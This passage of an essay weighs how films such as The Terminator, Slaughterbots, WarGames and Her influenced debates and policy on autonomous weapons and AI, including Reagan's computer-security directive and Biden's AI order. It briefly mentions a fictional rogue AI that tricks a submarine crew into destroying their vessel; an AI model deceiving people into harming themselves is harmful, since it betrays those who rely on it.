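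Carpenter gives fiction a different role, as common ground between otherwise hostile policy communities. An army lawyer and a disarmament campaigner who disagree about everything on the agenda may both know Skynet. In an earlier blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter wrote that the silliness of such references can soften an ugly argument and make opponents feel they belong to the same group of nerds. This is a plausible account of the mood in a meeting, but delegations may still vote exactly as their governments instructed.

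Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the films matter more. In a passage from his book quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), he says he is "continually struck" by the influence of the *Terminator* films on the debate. He wonders whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. In a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, he describes heated arguments at the United Nations in which people talk past each other because some are picturing a Terminator and others are not.

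The surveys don't support Scharre's point about fear. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, Americans who had seen *The Terminator* were no more opposed to the weapons than those who hadn't, and in her experiment with Young, a reminder of films affected only the keenest fans. These findings don't undermine his point about talking past each other, which concerns what delegates have in mind. Such misunderstandings could also have practical effects, since every government could sign a treaty that banned only machines like the Terminator and keep all its weapons.

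One prominent campaigner has used fiction deliberately. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) recalls giving dozens of presentations, some at the United Nations, and leading a delegation of scientists to the White House. When this wasn't enough, he started a petition that 30,000 people signed and came up with the idea for a short film that millions watched. In the film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), swarms of tiny drones recognize faces and kill people with small explosive charges. The drones don't look human, become conscious or hate anybody. The film tries to replace the picture of a hostile, humanlike machine with a more accurate one, although Russell doesn't offer evidence that it changed a government's position.

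For years, neither films nor reports led to a rule. Talks in December 2021 ended without a ban, and Fortune (2021) quoted Sharkey calling them "a complete failure". On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

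*The Terminator* was as famous in 2021, when the talks failed, as it was in 2026, when they made progress, so its fame can't explain the difference. But the weapons had changed. Fortune reported in 2021 that armies were beginning to use systems that can select targets without human oversight, so delegates have real weapons to discuss as well as films. Some scholars blame science-fiction imagery for the delay, arguing that it won the cause supporters but hid how complicated the weapons are. That is possible, but the opposition of large military powers is a simpler explanation.

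### What presidents watched

Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mentions research suggesting that popular culture shaped how policymakers understood security problems during the Cold War. The best-known case is Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer that he mistakes for a games company's and starts a simulated nuclear war, which the machine tries to fight for real.

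The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, in a meeting with advisers and members of Congress, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

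This story is better than most of its kind because Reagan asked about the film's plot within days of seeing it. The film was also accurate. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning since the 1960s that outsiders could get into networked computers. Reagan's officials checked the idea before they acted on it, and their directive dealt with intruders, not with a computer trying to win a war.

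Joe Biden's case is weaker evidence that films influence decisions about AI. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In that film a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into destroying their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty to worry about.

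But Biden had also seen fake images of himself and learned how software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Seven leading AI companies agreed to safety commitments at the White House on 21 July, nine days after the film's release in American cinemas, so officials must have been working on the subject before the film opened. Nothing in the order seems to need the film to explain it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

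An anecdote like Reagan's can show that a film prompted a powerful person to ask a question. To show that the film changed policy, we would need to know what officials were already planning and what they would have done if the president had not seen it. Such anecdotes are also a skewed sample, because Reagan watched several hundred films as president and people rarely mention the ones that prompted no question.

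### OpenAI and the voice of *Her*

Companies sometimes want people to think of a film. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation in a warm, playful tone. The same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" on social media. Many people thought that Sky, one of the available voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha in *Her*.

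A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to be the voice of ChatGPT and that she had refused. She said he approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. She had hired lawyers. OpenAI stopped offering Sky, but said that the voice belonged to a different actress and that it had never intended a resemblance. The Washington Post then reported, citing documents and interviews, that the company had hired this actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The evidence that OpenAI set out to copy Johansson is therefore mixed, but Altman himself made the comparison with the film.

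Scarlett Johansson recalled Sam Altman saying that her voice would be "comforting to people". If he did, he expected a film to make the public more willing to talk to a machine, much as Kirby thinks films can make a new technology seem normal. He also seems to have expected people to remember Samantha's charm in *Her* better than her departure. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether users believed ChatGPT's Sky voice more readily than the others. All the voices read out answers from the same model, so the choice of voice did not affect how likely an answer was to be wrong.
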